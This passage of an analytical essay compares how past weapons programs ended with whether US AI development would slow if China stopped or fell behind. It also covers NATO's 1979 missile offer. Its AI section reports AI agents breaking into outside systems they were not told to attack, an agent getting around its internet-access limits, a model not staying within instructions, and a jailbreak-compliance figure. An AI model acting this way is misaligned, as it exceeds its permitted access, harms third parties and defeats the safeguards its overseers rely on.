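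The program had few people to defend it. It never employed more than about 400 people at once, and the armed forces had little say in it. Officials put the cost at 70 million rand a year, though the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that won the 1994 election, suspected that the government had hidden millions more. The program was ready to grow. A new $10 million weapons plant had just opened, and the state arms company had plans for a mobile nuclear missile, which the government had not yet approved.

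De Klerk said that the threat had gone. Under an agreement of December 1988, Cuba was to withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola and South Africa was to give up Namibia. Moscow was also reducing its aid to Angola and the ANC. Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reports that when de Klerk revealed the bombs in 1993, he pointed to the Cuban withdrawal and the end of the Cold War. In Gulf News' *South Africa*, he also mentioned the fall of the Berlin Wall. The Wall fell on 9 November 1989, about six weeks after he appointed the committee, so it cannot have prompted the review. The Angolan agreement is a more plausible cause.

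A change of leader also mattered. De Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, stayed in office for almost eight months after the Angolan agreement and kept the bombs. De Klerk had "always seriously doubted" that they made sense, according to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme*. The foundation is sympathetic to him, but the speed of the review supports its account.

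Babbage doubts that the end of the threat alone led South Africa to give up its bombs, because they were cheap and secret, and keeping a few would not have endangered the country. She also cites William Long and Suzette Grillot, who argue that the real danger to the government was a revolt by the country's black population, which nuclear weapons could not deter. Another common explanation is that de Klerk wanted to join the Western democracies. But the committee advised him to keep the dismantling secret, so destroying the bombs could not have impressed anyone at first, although joining the treaty could.

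Babbage thinks de Klerk's government mainly wanted to keep the bombs from its successor. She draws on the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies join human rights treaties partly to bind the governments that will follow them. By destroying the bombs and signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, de Klerk could stop an ANC government from using nuclear weapons or passing the technology to its friends.

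Neither side of this argument has much direct evidence. South African History Online reports that some American and British officials suspected the motive at the time, but that surviving records do not confirm it and most participants have denied it. De Klerk is among those who denied it, though The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* doubts that his security officials shared his reasoning. The denials are weak evidence, because no one who hoped to negotiate with the ANC would have admitted to such a fear. The ANC's suspicions are not proof either. Terence McNamee, an analyst quoted by Inter Press Service, thought that most senior ANC leaders believed the explanation, and noted that even Nelson Mandela did not learn of the dismantling until de Klerk announced it.

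The dates don't establish whether the government dismantled the bombs to keep them from the ANC. The committee reported about three months before de Klerk released Mandela and legalised the ANC, when majority rule was still uncertain, but a president planning to negotiate with the ANC could foresee that it might win. De Klerk's haste fits this explanation slightly better than the others, since a government that expected to stay in power could have left six cheap bombs in a vault for years. However, South Africa kept the bomb-grade uranium under international inspection, and the ANC government inherited it in 1994. A government determined to leave its successor nothing would probably have sold or diluted it.

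All these explanations are consistent with a prudent decision to disarm. After South Africa withdrew from the war in Angola, the bombs prevented less harm, while isolation and an uncertain political transition made them riskier to keep. De Klerk could think the country safer without them even if he wasn't sure it would never face another enemy.

### The cuts of 1991 and 1992

President Bush announced large nuclear cuts on 27 September 1991, after a failed coup in the Soviet Union and three months before the country dissolved. He stopped work on missiles that would move by rail or road and cancelled the SRAM II, a short-range nuclear missile for bombers. According to Savannah River National Laboratory (2013), he also removed tactical nuclear weapons from the Navy's normal deployments, with some to be eliminated and the rest stored. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar measures, including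 giving up a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers. In January 1992 Bush made further cuts, and Yeltsin responded with more.

These were parallel promises, and no treaty bound either side. NATO, by contrast, had made its 1979 plan to deploy new missiles in Europe conditional on arms talks. A government that expects to negotiate has a reason to keep even a weapon it does not want, because the other side may give up something in return. Bush invited the Soviets to respond but did not wait for them, so he did not need to keep the unwanted missiles to trade. But neither side could inspect what the other had done, and American officials have since complained that Russia did not keep all its promises.

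Two of the cancelled missiles were already in political trouble. The Air Force had planned to deploy 200 MX (Peacekeeper) missiles, each with ten warheads, in a way that would let them survive a Soviet attack. Zwart (2012) describes how rivalry between the services, arms control and a struggle between Reagan and Congress reduced the plan to 50 missiles in existing silos. *The politics of Peacekeeper Rail Garrison* explains that after Congress capped the number in silos in 1985, the Air Force proposed putting another 50 on trains, which would wait at military bases and move onto the public railways in a crisis.

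A 1983 presidential commission proposed the small ICBM, nicknamed Midgetman, as a mobile missile to complement the MX. Its strongest supporters were in Congress, while the Air Force preferred the MX, and the two missiles competed for the same money. Bush asked Congress for both in 1989. In September 1991 he gave up Midgetman's mobile launcher, which left the missile to sit in a silo like the Minuteman, with little to justify its cost. He cancelled it four months later.

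The SRAM II was behind schedule and had trouble with its rocket motor. The Air Force had already taken its predecessor off alert because of safety concerns. Cancelling the SRAM II left bombers with fewer options, but they kept their nuclear role because they could still carry cruise missiles and nuclear bombs.

Military planners seem to have accepted these losses while protecting what they valued more. Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) lists their priorities after the cuts, including keeping multiple warheads on submarine missiles, modernising the remaining forces and preserving the capacity to add warheads later. Planners would give up the least useful hedge first whether they were judging honestly or defending a budget. Either way, the choice suggests that a president can more easily end several programs at once if he spares the one the military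 values most.

### The A-12 and the Crusader

The A-12 was a stealth bomber meant to fly from Navy carriers. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was in good shape. Weeks later the contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, told the Navy that they could not finish on time or for the agreed price. The contract price was fixed, so they needed the government's help to continue.

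The Pentagon had paid the two companies about $2.7 billion for the A-12 without getting an aircraft that could fly. Cheney said that nobody could tell him how much more it would cost to finish. Officials can't apply the forward-looking rule without that figure, and without it they can easily assume that a nearly completed project is a bargain. Cheney refused to rescue the contract and cancelled the A-12 on 7 January 1991. The Soviet threat was fading by then, but cost and delay ended the program. The Navy bought an enlarged version of its F/A-18 fighter instead, and the companies fought the government in court until 2014.

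The Army had wanted better artillery to fight Soviet forces in Europe, and it kept developing the Crusader, a heavy self-propelled gun, for more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cancelled it in May 2002, after the government had spent about $2 billion of an expected $11 billion. He preferred guided shells and rockets, and thought the gun was too heavy to move quickly to distant wars.

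While Rumsfeld was still deciding whether to cancel the Crusader, Army officials sent Congress arguments that cancellation would cost soldiers' lives. Legislators from Oklahoma, where United Defense planned to assemble the gun, also objected. Congress allowed the Crusader's cancellation but funded other artillery, and United Defense began developing a lighter cannon that used some of the same technology. Another defense secretary cancelled that cannon in 2009. Kurth would have called the new contract a follow-on, although in this case it helped Congress accept a cancellation.

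### The endings compared

| Program | Had the threat gone? | Substitute | Constituency | Stage | Who ended it | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons, 1969 | No | Nuclear weapons | Weak | Complete, with stocks | President | Partly |
| South African bombs, 1989–91 | Mostly | Conventional forces | Weak | Six complete | President | Yes |
| Rail-based MX, 1991 | Fading | MX in silos; submarines | Fairly strong but divided | Development | President | No |
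| Midgetman, 1992 | Soviet state gone, arsenal still there | Minuteman III | Fairly strong but divided | Flight testing | President | No |
| SRAM II, 1991 | Fading | Cruise missiles and bombs | Moderate | Development | President | No |
| A-12, 1991 | Fading | F/A-18 | Strong | Development, not flown | Defense secretary | Mostly |
| Crusader, 2002 | Yes, since 1991 | Existing guns, guided weapons | Strong | Prototype testing | Defense secretary | No |

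In every case, a president or defense secretary ended the program, and each had another way to do at least part of the weapon's job. It helped if the leader had not started the program, as with Nixon, de Klerk and Rumsfeld, but this was not essential. Bush reversed his own request for the two mobile missiles, and Cheney cancelled an aircraft he had recently defended. Theories of escalation predict that both men would find these reversals especially hard.

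The programs differ in the other columns. The threat still existed when Nixon acted, while the Crusader program continued for a decade after its threat disappeared. Governments ended programs with finished weapons as well as programs still in development. Secrecy helped de Klerk by keeping the program small and out of public debate, but it also protected the Soviet biological program from people who might have stopped it.

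Some programs survived even though leaders opposed them or substitutes existed, which makes leadership and substitutes seem less decisive. Cheney tried for years to cancel the V-22, and Yeltsin ordered an end to biological weapons work but did not gain control of the military institutes. The Marines could have bought helicopters instead of the V-22, and the Air Force had bombers other than the B-2. Leaders probably need a substitute to make a cancellation acceptable, but having one does not ensure success.

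The strength of a program's constituency seems to better explain which programs ended, especially if its members can appeal to someone able to overrule the leader. South Africa's 400 bomb workers had nobody to appeal to, while the V-22's supporters could turn to Congress, which restored the money. The Crusader had similar supporters and still ended, perhaps because they could accept another gun in its place. Nixon's decision also left work for some of the old workforce, since defensive research continued and the government turned other laboratories over to cancer research.

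But these programs' supporters may seem weak only because they lost. If Congress had saved the Crusader, its survival would have been credited to the Army and the Oklahoma legislators. A fair test would rate the strength of each program's supporters before anyone knew the outcome, and nobody has done that for these cases. Seven programs are also too few to separate causes that often occur together, and five of them come from one country between 1991 and 2002. All seven were chosen because they ended, so any feature they share may be just as common among programs that continued.

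The A-12 and the V-22 can be compared more closely because Cheney tried to end both at about the same time, and each had large contractors and a service that wanted it. The V-22 had already flown, and its supporters could campaign for it openly. Much of the A-12 was secret, its managers had misled their superiors, and its contractors could not finish it unless Cheney bailed them out. Congress could save the V-22 just by continuing to fund it, while saving the A-12 would have required Congress to take over a failing contract at a price nobody could estimate.

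## Whether AI development would slow if the rival fell behind or stopped

Cheney could cancel the A-12 because the government was its only customer. Nobody in Washington could end American AI development the same way, because private companies pay for most of it and sell the results to the public. But officials and executives often justify its speed by pointing to a rival, as earlier governments did with bombers and missiles. If China stopped developing advanced AI or fell far behind, they would lose that argument, though the companies might carry on just as fast.

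### The race argument

People who make the race argument say a country or company must keep developing AI quickly because a rival would otherwise develop it first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* also quotes his warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins.

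Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has applied the argument to safety. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. He was comparing two dangers, as the prudential rule requires, but a sound comparison would need an estimate of how large each one is.

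Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a policy paper called *2028* in May 2026. *2028* warns that powerful AI could strengthen China's army and let the Chinese government automate surveillance and repression that now require large numbers of people. The company wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, mainly by denying it advanced chips and preventing "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

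Anthropic also argues that a close race would make everyone less careful, because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

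Anthropic's argument implies that a country far enough ahead could safely slow down, whereas Bessent's would rule out a pause while China continued. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since Chinese companies compete with it and, by its account, copy its models. Its figures are therefore worth checking, though this interest doesn't make them wrong.

The paper sometimes calls the contest a "race", but cautions that the word can wrongly suggest a finish line. It describes a continuing competition over models' capabilities, their use at home, their sale abroad and political stability. This description is probably more accurate, but it also makes the threat harder to end. If China were two years behind in capabilities, it could still sell cheap models around the world, and Anthropic says this might outweigh its disadvantage.

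### Whether China is running the same race

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* compares people who work on AI with two groups that overestimated a rival, the atomic physicists of 1939 and the missile analysts of 1957. Belfield advises people to check that there is a race before joining it.

The physicists could hardly have checked their rival's progress in 1939. Today's AI researchers can check more easily because they can download and test many Chinese models, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile. But they can't test unreleased models, and Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best ones private.

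Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Chinese leaders have different goals for AI from the many Americans in the field who are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. China's main national AI plan concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and use in physical machines.

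Published plans are weak evidence of what a government does in secret, as Biopreparat's civilian cover stories showed. The missing computing centre is better evidence against a crash program, which would need huge numbers of chips and would be hard to hide. Still, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. On 8 September American security agencies accused several Chinese companies of copying from American models on a large scale, potentially "with Chinese government awareness". Chinese companies therefore seem to be chasing the leading American models, but there is much less evidence of a state crash program.

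China's emphasis on practical uses also does not prove that its leaders would reject AGI if they had the resources to pursue it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money. The laboratories' plans might change if they had more of both.

### Who promoted the story

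According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when Beijing announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the government, telling American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch.

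Other companies found the argument effective against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used it before the Senate in 2018. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

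Companies with opposing interests have also cited China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says America will win by keeping its chips from China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America will win by selling them there. Both may sincerely fear China and disagree about how to respond. But when a threat can justify almost any policy, a company has little reason to ask whether the threat still exists.

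The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of an AI race, arguing that nobody can win one in a lasting way because knowledge about AI leaks so quickly. In their view, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later.

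Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades because the manufacturing skill is hard to copy. A lead in AI might also last if models became able to improve themselves, since the country with the best model would then improve fastest. They doubt that the gains would compound quickly enough to preserve the lead. But they wrote in May, and by September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that such self-improvement had begun across the industry. If he is right, a small lead may matter more than they thought.

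The commentator Stefan Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. In his view, a slightly better model does not obviously give a country military dominance, because factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh them.

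### What each explanation predicts

China could lose the race by stopping its development of advanced models, with inspectors confirming that it had stopped, or by continuing and falling two years behind.

| Explanation | If China verifiably stopped | If China fell two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence | Large slowdown, with some research kept as a hedge | Moderate slowdown that uses up part of the lead |
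| Sunk costs | Companies finish half-built data centres but start fewer new ones | Much the same, but weaker |
| Institutions | Companies and officials name a new rival and go on resisting regulation | They warn that the lead is fragile |
| Other purposes | Private spending barely changes | Private spending barely changes |

The prudential prediction is that a government will be willing to slow down if its lead over a rival is large, and reluctant if it is small. If the United States were 24 months ahead and halved its pace while China continued at full speed, it would lose half a month of its lead every month and still be 12 months ahead after two years. With a lead of only six months, the same policy would bring the two countries level after one year.

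The United States would lose less of its lead by slowing if Arbel and Tokson are right about leaks. Suppose China's pace fell to three-quarters of normal when the American pace halved, because Chinese companies had less to copy. The American lead would then shrink by only a quarter of a month each month, and after two years it would still be 18 months.

Sunk costs should matter less for AI than they did for a single missile program. A company has to keep buying new chips to train better models, so most of next year's spending is still a choice. If China stopped developing AI and companies only finished the buildings they had started, spending should fall within a few years.

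The institutional explanation and the explanation from other purposes are harder to tell apart, because both predict that work would continue. They differ on who would keep it going. Companies need no new enemy if customers and scientists want better models for their own sake, but if companies depend on government contracts and favourable laws, they should look for a new enemy quickly, as Powell did in November 1989.

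If China stopped developing AI, American laws would probably change sooner than spending. American companies mostly use the race with China to argue for lighter regulation, faster building permits and military contracts. Arbel and Tokson expect that without a race "development would not stall", but companies would take more time to test their systems.

### What would keep AI going without China

AI companies now have many paying customers. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI was close to $70 billion in late September. If both reports are right, the two companies together take in revenue at a rate of about $135 billion a year.

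Capital spending is far larger. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies plan to spend 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Some of that money pays for ordinary warehouses and computing services, but the companies are plainly building for customers they do not yet have, and they can lose a great deal if those customers never arrive. Their investors would have the same hopes and fears if China dropped out.

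The leading AI laboratories would also still compete with each other. Arbel and Tokson note that they change places on the performance rankings from month to month. Amodei has warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". If China stopped developing AI, OpenAI would still lose customers whenever Anthropic released a better model.

Many researchers also want AI for science and medicine. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. People would still have these hopes if the race ended. The hopes might even weaken the case for slowing down, because with a delay, more people who are ill now could die before a cure is found.

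The dates suggest that these purposes came before competition with China. Altman and his partners founded OpenAI in 2015, two years before the American alarm about China, and Google had been working on AI for even longer. By the test used for the missile program, competing with China was not the original purpose. But those early efforts were tiny compared with today's, and the purpose that started the work does not necessarily explain spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Revenue and the rivalry between American companies explain more of that spending.

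### Whether spending followed the gap

If Americans spend mainly to stay ahead of China, they should spend more when China gets close and ease off when it falls behind. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the gap in reasoning models looked like about four months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months", and that September President Trump claimed a lead of one to two years. If the lead was growing, the four companies should have begun to ease off, but they were increasing their spending by 77%.

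The gap in computing power also seems to be widening. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of AI, so by its own measure China was falling further behind while American spending rose.

The pace of progress hardly changed either. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That period began before R1's release and ended with American officials boasting of a large lead.

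These comparisons are only suggestive. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and Trump wanted to sound strong, so their estimates of the gap are not a consistent series. In late September the research firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's best model 58 on its index, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46 for its own, but nobody can convert that 12-point difference directly into months. Supporters of the race argument can also reply that the lead exists because spending has not slowed.

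If companies spend more whether China is close or far behind, China's position cannot explain much of the change in their spending.

### The pauses of 2026

American companies stopped some of their work in 2026 for reasons unrelated to China. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack the site.

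Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it released a new model in early September.

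OpenAI stopped again later that month, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions in tests.

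OpenAI's competitors did not wait. Elon Musk's company released Grok 4.6 in August, during OpenAI's first pause or just after it ended. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

These pauses contradict the claim that a company can never stop while its rivals continue, but they don't show that it could stop for long. Two weeks is about 4% of a one-year lead, so OpenAI risked little against China, though perhaps more against Anthropic. Both companies also had ordinary business reasons to pause, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws.

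The pauses also support a modest version of the prudential account. The companies slowed when they saw a danger in their own work (*R* in the earlier rule), and OpenAI restarted its largest run within weeks. But this was prudence about accidents, and these events don't show how the companies would have acted if the danger from China had shrunk and their own systems had behaved perfectly.

### Amodei's call to slow down

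On 12 September Amodei went further and argued that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved as badly might be able to take over the entire internet.

He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not propose to halt training. His plan has three parts:

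1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts such agreements between competitors.
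3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

China matters mainly to the last part, so Amodei evidently thought American companies could do a good deal without China. He also wanted to preserve the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them in other countries.

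A country that plans to slow down by a year needs to be at least a year ahead, or to slow its rival as well. Under such a plan, China would be asked to accept a disadvantage in return for a safety benefit that Americans would control. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the state-backed Global Times called Anthropic's essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same week, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

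A second state newspaper, China Daily, said the American companies feared Chinese competition and wanted to weaken it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The charge has some basis, since Anthropic had asked for the same chip controls in May, before it called for a slowdown. However, the Chinese government's standards body has also warned that AI might escape human control, and China Daily supported talks about the risks.

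The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company all expressed support for Amodei. Alberto, who commented on the essay in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the proposal was well timed, partly because China was too far behind to threaten Western dominance. If so, the leaders were proposing to give up some of a comfortable lead for safety, which is the closest anyone has come to fulfilling the prudential prediction. But Amodei's stated reasons were the new dangers of AI itself. He might have written the same essay if China had been close, though fewer of his competitors might then have agreed with it.

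### Why Trump refused the brakes

Trump rejected the idea within two days, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that others wanted to hold the United States back because it was far ahead of China, and that he intended to keep that lead.

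His administration had also argued that the United States had to hurry 20 months earlier, when China seemed close rather than far behind. After R1 suggested in January 2025 that China had nearly caught up, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's safety rules.

At the Washington event on 8 September, Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not. El Financiero's *EU advierte que ‘no habrá pasado mañana’ si China toma delantera* (2026) reports that he said in Dallas the same day that Chinese companies could never overtake American ones because they only copied them. He compared this to copying a classmate's homework, which never earns a better mark than the classmate's.

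If Chinese companies can only copy, they would not take the lead during an American pause. Bessent could answer that they would at least catch up, and might then learn to make progress without American models. That is a reasonable concern about a long pause but a weak objection to a short one. The Straits Times suggests that he was also addressing Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. He may have portrayed Chinese companies as a threat to persuade those Americans, and as backward to please an audience that wanted to hear about American strength.

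An official who would speed up AI development whether the rival was ahead, close or far behind is no longer using the rival's position as evidence. Team B's treatment of Soviet submarine detection had a similar flaw. But Trump may believe that a larger lead is always better. That would be consistent, but then no Chinese failure short of a complete stop could lead him to slow down.

### The talks with China

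The American lead in AI may have made talks with China easier. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan says that Trump's confidence about being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

At their September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power station by themselves, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, a warning could keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, in which Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and Beijing calls it AI.

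Bessent described the limits of the talks on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release but said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government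 has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent also thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.

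The talks could still help later, because governments that already exchange warnings and testing methods would find it easier to verify a slowdown if they wanted one. So far they have treated AI much as Washington and Moscow treated nuclear weapons when they set up a hotline, as a danger to manage while both sides keep building.

### People who left

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that his side had no rival. Researchers who have left AI companies have mostly said instead that they fear what their own side is building. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before all his company shares had vested, so he gave up the rest.

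Unlike Rotblat, he could also speak freely. American legislators called for new rules after warnings from Coxon and another Anthropic researcher, and Alberto credits Coxon's resignation with helping to make fears about AI mainstream. In October, people who had recently left AI companies spoke at a New York City Council hearing on the risks. A public departure can change the public debate even if the company replaces the person within weeks.

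People who leave an AI company can also speed up AI development. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its rapid progress alarmed them, according to Transformer, and they went on to build its strongest competitor. They hoped to show that a careful company could succeed, and they may have made the industry safer in some ways, but they also gave OpenAI a new reason to hurry. Another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, called for enormous investment to beat China in a widely read 2024 essay. He then started a fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, and he now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

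If China stopped developing AI, a researcher who had joined mainly to counter China would have to decide, as Rotblat did, whether to leave. But there may be few such researchers. For someone who came for the science, the salary or a cure for cancer, that would be no reason to leave.

### Evidence that would settle the question

AI development is harder to stop and harder to study than the earlier weapons programs. The Manhattan Project had one sponsor and a clear product, so Roosevelt or Truman could have ended it with an order. AI has many sponsors in several countries. A company that quits loses its customers to competitors, and there is no agreed point at which the work is finished.

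It would also be hard to verify that China had stopped. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but companies use the same chips to train new models and to run old ones for customers. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for, much as weapons inspectors have to learn why a laboratory is growing anthrax. Even if China stopped training new models, it would still have all the ones it had already built, including many that anyone can download.

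If inspectors did confirm that China had stopped, the most useful evidence would be the orders American companies placed in the following year. Construction already under way would be weak evidence, because a company might sensibly finish it anyway. If new orders for chips and buildings fell sharply while customer demand stayed the same, China must have been an important cause of the spending. If orders hardly changed, other purposes or institutions were keeping the work going. Researchers could distinguish between those two explanations by checking whether the companies that relied most on government contracts were also the first to cite a new enemy.

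The same test would work less well if China only fell behind, since companies could still say that it might catch up. Outsiders would need a measure of the gap from people with no stake in the result, and American leaders would have to say beforehand how large a lead they considered sufficient. Trump already claims that the United States has roughly the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wanted, yet he cites it as a reason to continue.

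The best available evidence may be what companies tell investors. Chief executives have good reason to mention China when they speak to Congress, but when they ask investors for $30 billion, they have to explain who will pay for the product and can be sued for misleading investors. If companies' internal plans for new data centres depend on forecasts of customer demand and on what other American companies are building, and would be the same without China, then a halt to Chinese AI development would probably not slow the companies much.

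## Exit conditions and sunset clauses

An exit condition is a stated event that ends or pauses a program. A government or company that builds something only because a rival is building it could set one by saying in advance what the rival would have to do for the work to stop. A sunset clause is simpler, because it ends a program or legal power on a set date unless someone renews it. Both commit leaders before they have factories to protect or new uses in mind.

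### NATO's offer of 1979

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile, three-warhead missile that could reach every capital in Western Europe. On 12 December 1979, NATO (1979) announced that the United States would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe. In the same communiqué it supported an American offer to negotiate equal and verifiable limits on such missiles.

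In its communiqué, NATO called a commitment to deploy necessary and said only that it would examine its requirements "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations". It did not make deployment depend on whether the Soviet Union stopped deploying SS-20s, although people often remember the decision as a conditional promise. An editors' summary published with a copy of the text describes deployment from 1983 "provided that" the Soviet Union had not stopped deploying SS-20s by then.

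President Reagan made the condition explicit on 18 November 1981 with his "zero option", an offer to cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. Many people suspected that his officials had chosen terms Moscow was sure to refuse, since the Soviets would be giving up existing missiles in exchange for American ones not yet deployed. In 1982 the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. The Soviets also objected that the talks left out British and French nuclear weapons, according to iiab.live's *NATO Double-Track Decision*.

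By autumn 1983, huge crowds across Western Europe were protesting against the missiles. The West German parliament approved deployment that November, the first Pershings arrived, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. For more than a year, the offer seemed to have produced only more missiles on both sides.

In June 1984 the Dutch government set a stricter condition, saying it would accept 48 cruise missiles if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s deployed on 1 November 1985. NATO counted 441, and the Dutch agreed to take the missiles.

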